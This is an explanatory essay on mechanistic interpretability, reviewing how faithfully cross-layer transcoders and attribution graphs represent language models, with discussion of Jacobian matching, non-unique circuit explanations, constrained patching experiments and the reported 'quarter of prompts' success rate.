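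Olah then repeated one list, $\mathbf{p}$, in the training data. It has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. When $\mathbf{p}$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The original network has no such unit and treats every list in the same way, so the memorisation comes entirely from the transcoder's own training.

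The sparsity penalty again causes this. On $\mathbf{p}$, the correct solution needs three active features, one for each 1, and the memorised solution needs only one, so memorising reduces the penalty from about $3\lambda$ to about $\lambda$. The features for the first three numbers shift slightly so that they stay inactive on $\mathbf{p}$. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on how often the list was repeated multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

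This could be relevant to the MIT licence, because many software projects contain exact copies of it. A CLT might develop features for the licence whether or not the language model relies on memory for that text. But the connection is uncertain, because Lange also mentions that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences. The team had expected these sequences to be the easiest and could not yet explain the poor results.

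To detect the problem, Olah compares Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Take a simple version of the memorised feature, which adds $\mathbf{p}\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to the output. On $\mathbf{p}$ itself, the sum is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the first three outputs are 1, 1 and 1, as they should be. Now lower the first input to 0.9. The original network gives 0.9, 1, 1, but the memorised feature gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. For these three numbers, the Jacobians at $\mathbf{p}$ are

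$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the substitute, each depends on all three.

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise this difference during training by adding the term

$$\left\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\right\|_F^2,$$

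the sum of the squared differences between all entries. Computing the full tables for a large model would be very expensive, but one can estimate the term cheaply by checking how both layers respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy example, the added term removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

The new term has at least two problems. First, the transcoder can satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian but contribute almost nothing to the output. The tanh penalty makes this harder. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also take part in other features, a small change in the input slightly affects those other features too. Olah considers these side effects an artefact of superposition that a good explanation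 should leave out. He asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

### Jacobians in real transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* made the same comparison in real language models, with per-layer transcoders. The paper calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features matched the MLP's Jacobian fairly well and accounted for most of the transcoder's overall agreement with it, while the other features matched it poorly. Neuron features make up between 58 and 83 per cent of all feature activity in late layers of the Gemma 3 models, with a higher share in the larger models. The early layers of the two models that the paper examines more closely have hardly any neuron features.

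A poor match could mean that most other features describe steps the MLP doesn't take. It could also come from the blurring that Olah expects from superposition, since a feature spread over many neurons would be the hardest to detect in the Jacobian. The paper's second argument, that the other features mostly fail to reappear when training starts from another seed, is stronger for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were neuron features. In one with about a million, 10,500 of 22,000 were, so more than half of the recurring features didn't correspond to a single neuron.

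*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It tests interpretability methods on a model whose true features are known, comparing what each learned feature writes with what the true feature writes. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for SAEs, and the ranking held for several types of dictionary. Training a dictionary to imitate a computation seems to bring its features closer to the real ones, in line with Olah's sorting comparison. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoders' features were only roughly right even though their reconstruction error was only 1 per cent.

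Per-layer transcoders are therefore an imperfect standard for judging CLTs. When the two differ, as they do on the MIT licence, one or both are missing something.

### Whether there is only one right explanation

So far we have assumed that the original model has one mechanism, which a substitute captures or fails to capture. This is reasonable for the Boolean network, because the researchers chose every weight. But for trained networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual tests don't single out one explanation.

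Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute a single XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

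These tests don't involve changing intermediate values, so Méloux and colleagues also ran a causal test, which might be stricter. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could play the part of each algorithm's intermediate steps. For a match, changing the neurons had to affect the model's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

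Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match under the causal test, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

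Some of these numbers are less dramatic than they look, because two explanations count as conflicting even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of conflicting explanations, at least up to four tasks, presumably because less of the network was spare. Language models perform many more tasks, so they may leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not apply to language models, but they think it is up to others to show why the problem would disappear.

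They also discuss whether this matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Several explanations can likewise be good enough if their purpose is to help someone predict or control a model. This is close to the position of the commenter who cared only about wrong predictions on unusual inputs. That position is harder to accept when the alternatives are "the model looked this up" and "the model worked this out", because someone deciding whether to trust the model on new problems needs to know which is true.

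Attribution graphs also face the problem of non-uniqueness, because even a graph that passed every available test might have rivals that would pass them too. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest doesn't solve this, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. In the Boolean network, the search for sparsity led the CLT away from the real circuit. Olah would treat faithfulness and simplicity as separate goals. A faithful but needlessly complicated explanation takes longer to understand, while an unfaithful one undermines the main reason for looking inside the model.

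### The argument that a graph explains the substitute first

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a philosophical conclusion from the use of substitutes. Their paper is mainly about a different tool, which translates an activation into an English description and checks the description by rebuilding the activation from it. They consider attribution graphs a better alternative because researchers can test a graph by intervening in the model, but they argue that graphs also have a weakness.

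Researchers can't draw such a graph directly from the original model, and need a substitute whose parts they can see. The argument therefore treats the graph as first of all an explanation of the substitute. Anthropic's researchers describe their graphs in the same way. The next premise is that what holds for the substitute holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful. Šekrst and Geld compare this with biology, where scientists study a mouse or a fly and draw conclusions about another species based on similarity. They add that people often question this assumption of similarity but seldom test it. They also say that interpretability researchers have taken the assumption from biology, where scientists took a century to spell it out.

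This premise is slightly too strong as stated. A claim about the original model could be true by luck, or because one part of an otherwise unfaithful substitute is accurate. In the Boolean example, the CLT correctly shows that the answer depends on all four inputs but misrepresents how the original model computes it. The premise does establish that, without evidence that the substitute is faithful, the graph alone gives no good reason to believe the claim.

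Šekrst and Geld's most disputable step is to count a CLT as faithful if its outputs match those of the original model. Comparing outputs can only reveal differences in behaviour, so two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs in tests would count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. The conclusion follows from that premise, but Anthropic defines faithfulness by how both models respond to perturbations, and CLT training compares activations at every layer, not just outputs.

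A weaker form of the argument still holds after this correction. The Boolean network shows that a CLT can match every layer's output and still have the wrong mechanism, so comparing each layer's output during training doesn't guarantee the right one. Perturbations reveal more, but any set of them is limited, and two mechanisms may respond alike to every change tried so far. The graph therefore explains the original model only as far as those tests can distinguish the two mechanisms.

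Šekrst and Geld qualify their conclusion with an example from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph includes a Texas feature as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California inside the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This tested the substitute's prediction on the original model, and a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to make predictions that fail. Šekrst and Geld therefore think the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The feature that the researchers changed still belongs to the transcoder, and the new answer doesn't establish that the original model handles "Texas" as a single unit.

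## What perturbation experiments can confirm

Perturbation experiments like swapping Texas for California have to use the original model, because the local replacement model would match the graph by definition. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, runs its tests in the original model for this reason. How much a successful experiment proves depends on how the researchers make the change and how precisely they predicted its effects.

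### Changing a feature without counting it twice

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding the change at each of them as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and 1 unit to that of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 produces its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. If a researcher removes the feature by subtracting 1 at layer 2, the output of layer 3 also falls by 1. If the researcher subtracts 1 at layer 3 as well, that layer's output falls by 2 in total, although the feature accounted for only 1. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

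Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer, along with the attention patterns.
2. They choose a feature, a range of layers, and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activation $a$. With $M=0$ they switch the feature off, and with $M=-1$ they reverse its activation.
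3. They run the model again. At each layer $\ell$ in the range, they ignore what the MLP would now compute and set its output to the recorded value plus the change in what the feature writes:
$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell}_{\text{recorded}} + (M-1)\,a\,\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell}.$$
4. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs work as usual. The researchers then compare the later features and the output probabilities with those of the first run.

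In the example, layer 3 starts from its recorded output, so it falls by exactly 1.

The drawback of fixing MLP outputs over a range of layers is that those outputs can't respond to the perturbation. If researchers perturb a layer 1 feature and fix the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 5, a layer 3 feature may react, but its reaction can't change the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5. If the range covered the whole model, no MLP output could respond, so there would be no hypothesis to test.

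An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range. It captures knock-on effects, but only those that the replacement model predicts, and errors build up as the researchers repeatedly convert activations into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

*Circuit Tracing* reports a perturbation experiment on the acronym prompt from the first section. Reversing the "Group" features lowered the probability of "DAG" from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, according to a diagram in the paper. The word "Group" clearly matters, as the graph suggests. But if it supplied only the last letter, we would expect D and A to stay in place. "DAM", "DAN" and "DAQ" keep them there but received only about 8 per cent between them. "ADA", which keeps D and A together but moves both one place later, received 85 per cent.

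### Taking 36 + 59 apart

The addition experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku show more clearly how a graph can be right in outline but wrong in detail. In the graph for 36 + 59, the last-digit features "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the "6 + 9" lookup feature, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to "the sum is about 92". The two routes meet in features for 95.

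Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit route but left most of the size route intact, including "about 92". The model then answered 98 with confidence. This looks like a striking confirmation because 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if the model had kept its estimate of a sum in the nineties but lost the 6 and added the 9 to itself.

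By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to treat such "numerology" with caution.

In both experiments, the tens digit survived the loss of a last-digit feature, so the model seems to work out the last digit and the rough size by partly separate routes. The reverse experiment also supports this, because suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size route but not the last-digit route. However, researchers can't use the graph to predict which wrong digit the model will produce, though someone who saw only the experiment that gave 98 would probably think they could.

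Changes to later features had less tidy effects. When the team reversed the "6 + 9" feature, the model spread its probability over a range of about five numbers. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the probability over a wider range, which the team thinks may come from the "about 92" features.

### Agreement across many features

Case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions hold, so the team also ran three systematic tests.

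In the first experiment, the researchers switched off every feature on 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence through all paths in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning a graph.

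The second test, also on 20 prompts, examined pairs of features. The team switched off the earlier feature, measured the relative change in the later one, and compared this change with the influence between them in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72. Pairs with a strong connection in the graph therefore tended to show large effects in the original model, and the team found few clear exceptions in the examples it plotted.

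A correlation of rankings doesn't show whether the effects had the predicted size. It doesn't show their direction either, because the team used absolute values on both sides. If one feature excites another in the graph but inhibits it in the original model, the pair could still count as agreement. The team calls its choice of layers for this test arbitrary. *DifFRACT* ran a related test with per-layer transcoders on the image model FLUX.1[schnell] and reports similar fidelity, so the result is probably not specific to CLTs or to language models.

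The third test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models at one token position, with attention frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's undisturbed activations from its disturbed ones. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two models' difference vectors was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

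A cosine of 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees, whatever the size of the effects. The error also depends on their size. If it is relative to the squared length of the effect in the original model, a substitute that predicted no effect at all would score 1. The two results fit together neatly. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8, the error is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

One layer on, then, the substitute seems to get the size of the effect about right and its direction roughly right.

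Further on, the discrepancies compound. Errors in direction grow gradually, while errors in size can become what the paper calls "catastrophically" large. The team suspects that normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change, but the substitute keeps the scale recorded on the undisturbed run.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but they predicted the size of a perturbation's effects less accurately, and there were signs that they predicted the direction slightly less accurately too. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to the CLT's. One layer after the perturbation, their squared error was lower than the CLT's, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

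These results depend on the kind of change. The team tried changes along random directions, changes along the directions that features respond to, and changes to an earlier feature. It considers the last kind the most realistic, because random directions may hardly matter to the model and the substitute is most sensitive to its own features' directions. For the largest dictionary of the 18-layer model, the cosine one layer later was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across the three kinds.

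Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay seems at odds with the success of their case studies. This may be partly because the case studies are an easier test. They mostly check whether a large group of features goes up or down, and a substitute can predict this correctly while getting many individual effects wrong.

### What a successful experiment leaves open

A successful perturbation gives the least support for the graph when it tests a direct edge. In the earlier invented example, a "Digital" feature has activation 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes an initial D. Reversing the "Digital" feature changes its activation by −8, so it changes the input to the second feature by −4. The same multiplication produced the edge in the graph. With attention frozen, this change in input is guaranteed if the perturbed range of layers ends where the second feature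 reads, and nearly guaranteed otherwise.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, a researcher who suppresses A gets the drop in B "for free". The real test is whether C and the word respond as expected. In the acronym example, the fall in "say _A" after suppressing "Analytics" is therefore weak evidence, while changes in "say DAG" and in the output are stronger. But these indirect effects often occur several layers later, where the substitute's predictions are least accurate.

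The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is also more persuasive than a change in another feature would be, because the answer is, as Šekrst and Geld note, the original model's own output. By contrast, when researchers report that "say DAG" fell, they have measured the model's activations with the CLT's own encoder.

Freezing attention narrows the test further. The team reasons that the experiment should keep the original attention patterns because the graph takes them as given. That is a fair way to check the edges, but it can hide a mechanism that works through attention. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, freezing the attention patterns fixed the model's answer, so a researcher who changed features under those conditions could easily conclude that the features had no effect on the choice.

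Researchers also usually change whole supernodes, because a single feature often carries only part of a step in the computation, and suppressing one of six similar features may do little. A successful experiment then confirms that the group matters, but provides little evidence about each member's edges. The group could still behave as expected even if two of the six features had no effect, or the opposite effect.

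Researchers using constrained patching must also choose a last layer, and because the features in a supernode write to different layers, no single choice is obviously correct. In the acronym experiments, the team tried several last layers for each supernode and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. This result shows that the features can affect the answer from some range of layers, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at the layers shown in the graph.

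The graph does support a more exact prediction, that the effect on the answer should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the researchers extend the range of perturbed layers. The "Analytics" features work mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, and the fixed MLP outputs stop those later features from passing the change on. Ameisen and colleagues plotted this effect for each "Analytics" feature, though with a large steering factor.

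To change the answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation, because setting it to zero was not enough. For instance, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the acronym, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear one. They note that this supernode has only one feature and acts on the answer indirectly. When they added an inactive feature, they often gave it an activation well above its usual level. More generally, they suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that an experiment captures only part of the mechanism.

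This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the features in the experiment are only part of the cause. Alternatively, the features may matter less than the graph indicates, and a large enough change in almost any direction would disturb the answer. JumpReLU activations are never negative, so no prompt could produce a value of −5 times the original, and the model may respond to such a value in ways it never does in normal use. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of an equally strong change to unrelated features.

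A failed experiment is also hard to interpret. Components that were inactive at first may compensate for the change, and if two mechanisms work in parallel, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses both. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" and say their circuit descriptions may be accurate at that level but could be improved substantially.

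### A mechanism that researchers already knew

Researchers can also check circuit tracing by applying it to a task that someone has already explained by other means. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two co-authors studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the completed year should be later than 1711. They found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, in a pattern that shifts with the starting year.

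Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model. The researchers drew a graph for the 1711 sentence and picked out the most influential features. They then varied the starting year across about 100 versions of the sentence and calculated which years each feature directly promoted or suppressed.

The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. Several activate just before larger numbers in ordinary text, and in the 1711 sentence they promote later years. But the match was only partial, because the feature with the strongest connection to the answer "18" promotes years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. For example, it would promote 62 even if the war had begun in 1790.

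Other features were very narrow. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. These features look more like entries in a lookup table than the earlier study's neurons do, and they resemble the shortcut that the CLT learned for the Boolean network. Another influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what this task requires. An unexpected feature promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it responds before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".

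Goodfire treats the result as support for CLTs, though some differences from the earlier study need explaining. One possible cause is that Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. The measure is also calculated for each feature separately, and researchers designed it for the original model's components, which, unlike CLT features, don't write to many layers at once. The study did not include perturbation experiments, so it can't show whether the model uses these features as the graph suggests.

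A perturbation on one prompt can seem to confirm a wrong label. Suppose a researcher labels the strongest feature "later than the starting year" and suppresses it on a sentence whose starting year is 1711. The probability of 1762 would probably fall, which would seem to confirm the label. But the same result would be expected if the feature represented "a large two-digit number". To distinguish the two labels, the researcher would need to test a different starting year, such as 1790.

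### Making the prediction first

Adding a control makes these experiments harder to pass. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group with a random set of features from outside all the labelled groups. The random set is the same size and is spread over the layers in the same way. If both sets change the answer equally often, the experiment doesn't support the labels. The match isn't perfect, since the random features may have less influence on the output than features chosen from the most important part of a graph.

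A prediction about a new prompt is a more demanding test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from May, gives an example. The question "What is the color of grass?" activates two features that both seem to represent green. Suppressing the first changes the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The researchers looked at which later features each one usually connects to and found that the second leads to features for colour codes in computer programs. They therefore expected it to matter for a question about the code for green. Suppressing it on that prompt changed the answer from 00FF00, the correct code, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

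The same team measured how well this works on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that feature. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the later connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means that the right feature ranked between second and third on average.

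Ten groups are a small sample, and the method ranks connections by TWERA, which handles suppression badly. Still, the scores suggest that the usual evidence for a feature's label is little help in predicting what changing the feature will do.

Ideally, according to Ameisen and colleagues, an attribution graph would predict how changing any feature, at any layer, affects any other feature. To test the acronym graph this way, a researcher would choose a new organisation's name and write down the predictions before running the experiment. They would state the layers and the steering factor, how far "say DA_" and "say DAG" should fall, which features should stay the same, and which acronym should replace the original. They would then run the experiment twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change, and count every wrong prediction as an error. By that standard, an answer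 of 91 instead of 92 would also be an error.

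## What success on a quarter of prompts means

A perturbation experiment tests one graph, and researchers usually run it on a graph that already looks clear. Someone studying a new prompt also wants to know how likely it is to produce a clear graph. The best-known estimate comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They add that the rate is hard to quantify precisely and that the examples in their paper are success cases.

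The figure is the share of prompts on which the method succeeded. It doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of the model, or a quarter of what happens on any one prompt. Even in the successful cases, the discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure also isn't the probability that a published case study is correct, because those studies come from the successful quarter and the team tested them further.

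Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. As precautions, they labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of perturbations, and they tried to run those experiments only after settling on a case. If they kept to this, they didn't choose cases because the experiments had come out well. But they did choose cases where they had found something interesting in the graph, so readers can't tell from these examples what a typical graph looks like.

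For some purposes, it hardly matters that the method succeeds on only a quarter of prompts. The team describes its case studies as existence proofs, and one well-tested poem is enough to show that a model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. The team also thinks these studies are the best way to judge the method, much as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. This is a reasonable standard for a scientist, who can study whichever prompts give clear graphs. It is less helpful to someone who has to explain a particular refusal or false statement and can't switch to an easier case.

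### What the figure leaves open

The team reports satisfying insight on "about a quarter" of prompts, but does not say which prompts it tried, how many there were, what counted as satisfying insight, or who decided. Readers would need this information to treat the figure as a success rate.

The choice of prompts alone could greatly change the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method succeeds on 40 per cent of short factual questions and 10 per cent of other prompts. A team that tests equal numbers of both will report 25 per cent. It will report 37 per cent if nine in ten of its prompts are factual questions, and 13 per cent if one in ten is.

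Researchers also adjust prompts. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" in front of 36 + 59 because their 18-layer model was much better at addition with this prefix. There is nothing wrong with this, but anyone counting successes has to decide whether a prompt that works only after rewording is one success in one attempt or one in two.

The number of prompts determines how much of the result could be luck. If a team draws 100 prompts at random and succeeds on 25, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of success rates that fit this result reasonably well:

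$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.18 \text{ to } 0.34.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, 0.25, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z = 1.96$ gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. The interval would run from 11 to 47 per cent with 5 successes in 20 prompts, and from 22 to 28 per cent with 250 in 1,000.

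Nobody can calculate such an interval for Anthropic's figure because there is no published count, and "about a quarter" may be a rough impression rather than a tally. The formula also assumes that the prompts are drawn at random from the population of interest. If researchers pick prompts that they expect to work or are curious about, trying more of them narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the success rate on other prompts.

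Whether a graph is satisfying depends on what the researcher wants to know. Haiku's graph for the Dallas question includes the Texas step and also direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well. The graph would satisfy a researcher who wanted to know whether the Texas step occurs at all, but it might not satisfy one who wanted to know how much the answer depends on that step.

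When the method finds no plan, it has failed only if the model made one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, so an empty result there could often be correct.

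People must then decide which graphs meet the criterion, and they may disagree even when their totals match. Suppose two researchers rate the same 100 graphs and each counts 25 successes. They may have only 18 successes in common, plus 7 that only the first accepts and 7 that only the second accepts. The success rate is then 18 per cent if both must accept a graph and 32 per cent if one is enough, a range nearly as wide as the interval for random sampling.

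Success probably also depends on the user's skill. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface takes some time to master, so a newcomer might succeed less often than the people who built it. Later studies still rely on skilled judgement. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, for example, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

### Next-token agreement of 50 and 98.7 per cent

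The one-quarter figure is easily confused with another from March 2025, the 50 per cent of cases in which the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original. A computer calculates the 50 per cent figure without anyone having to understand anything, and the figure concerns a different language model. One therefore can't combine the two to conclude, for instance, that researchers understood half of the prompts on which the substitute was right.

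The 50 per cent also depends heavily on the decision by Ameisen and colleagues to test only tokens that the original model predicted with less than 80 per cent confidence. To see why this makes the test harder, compare the logits of the model's two most probable tokens. The difference between them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives its first choice 40 per cent and its second 35 per cent, the difference is

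$$\ln(0.40/0.35) \approx 0.13,$$

and a small error in the substitute can reverse the order. If the probabilities are 99 and 0.5 per cent, the difference is about 5.3, some 40 times as large. By leaving out confident predictions, the team removed the tokens that a substitute matches most easily.

The 2026 study *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* reports much higher agreement. It examines how Qwen-3 models extract facts from conversations, decide what to do with stored facts, and answer questions from memory. The substitutes matched the original's most probable token in 98.7 per cent of cases for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and in 97.3 per cent for those with 4 and 8 billion. With 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, these percentages correspond to 148 and 146 matches out of 150, a difference of two prompts.

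The kind of substitute doesn't explain why agreement was so much higher in the Qwen study than for the 18-layer model. The Qwen study used per-layer transcoders, which matched the original model less often than CLTs did in Anthropic's tests. The transcoders for the smallest Qwen model have about 4.6 million features in total (163,840 in each of 28 layers), less than half as many as the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. Both differences should have lowered agreement, although the language models also differ.

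The prompts are a more likely reason. Each one ends partway through an answer in a fixed format, which limits what can come next. For example, the action to take on a stored fact can only be "add", "update", "delete" or "none". A substitute that matches the model on 99 per cent of easy tokens and 50 per cent of hard ones would score about 98 per cent on a test where 98 per cent of the tokens are easy, but 50 per cent on a test with only hard ones.

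Error terms may also explain the high agreement. The Qwen paper doesn't state whether the substitute included them in this test. If it did, the agreement is weak evidence about the features, because the error terms make the outputs match. The paper also measures how far the substitute's probabilities are from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It was only 0.0004 for the smallest model.

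In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.33 for a GPT-2 substitute with all its transcoders in place and no error terms, about 800 times the Qwen study's figure. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, and the Qwen study compared only the 100 highest-scoring tokens. Easy prompts could account for much of the gap, but anyone citing the 98.7 per cent should check which version of the substitute it describes.

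### Why these numbers don't measure understanding

A substitute can match the original model's predictions perfectly without helping anyone understand the model. If a researcher replaced each MLP layer with an exact copy of itself, the substitute would agree with the original on every token and be just as hard to interpret. A substitute that often disagrees with the original can still offer insight. Ameisen and colleagues call next-token agreement a "hard" test because a single error at any step can spoil the prediction, even if the substitute gets several earlier steps right.

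The Qwen study shows that a substitute can agree with the original model on nearly every prompt even when researchers can't confirm its explanation. For each task, the researchers switched off the ten features that recurred most often in the graphs. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer and compared that with the effect of switching off random active features in the same layers. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.259 when the model had to decide what to do with a stored fact. It was 0.004 for extracting facts and 0.012 for answering from memory, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers could therefore confirm a circuit for only one of the three tasks.

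A computer can calculate completeness and replacement scores without a human reader, before anyone has labelled the features. Shuffling all the labels at random would turn the graph into nonsense without changing its scores.

An average score also doesn't show how many graphs are good. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a new way of distributing active features over a CLT's layers, reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and an average completeness score of 0.902 on 100 prompts. These averages are useful for comparing one CLT with another, but an average of 0.617 could come from 100 graphs with similar scores, or from some that are nearly complete and others in which error nodes hide almost everything. Either way, the average doesn't show how many of the graphs a person could follow.

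Agreement and graph scores can move in opposite directions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained their GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the whole substitute's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers say that a different balance between their training goals might have avoided this drop.

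Ameisen and colleagues use the graph scores to track progress in training dictionaries and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, but they don't regard the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise. The scores are well suited to flagging these failures. A good score is much weaker evidence that the method has explained a prompt correctly, because the scores don't measure what freezing the attention patterns leaves out, as in the multiple-choice question about the Second World War.

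More recent work has not replaced the one-quarter figure. A search of research preprints found no figure published since March 2025 for the share of prompts understood, although one may exist elsewhere, such as in a blog post. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes feature interpretation as "bottlenecked by manual analysis" but still evaluates its own procedure with graph scores.

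### What other groups could explain

The joint report is the best source on how well the method works for people outside the original team. Several groups had rebuilt it, mostly for small open models. Their graphs were generally sensible, "with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces", and they reproduced many of the original findings.

Most of the successes it describes are on short prompts with a few recognisable steps. Like Haiku, Gemma-2-2B gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" both through Texas features and by a direct shortcut. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end, and these help it continue fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file could be what the suspect changed, or it could begin a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". When researchers altered these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

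Other results are harder to count as successes or failures. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", together with a dedicated rhyme feature. The graph shows that these features are involved, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

Addition, one of the best-studied cases, raises a similar difficulty. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite research by Kantamneni and others suggesting that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task show lookup-table features instead. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are essentially high- and low-precision versions of the helix method, but some important ones, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95, don't fit it. A researcher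 could be satisfied with the lookup-table account and never think to look for a helix.

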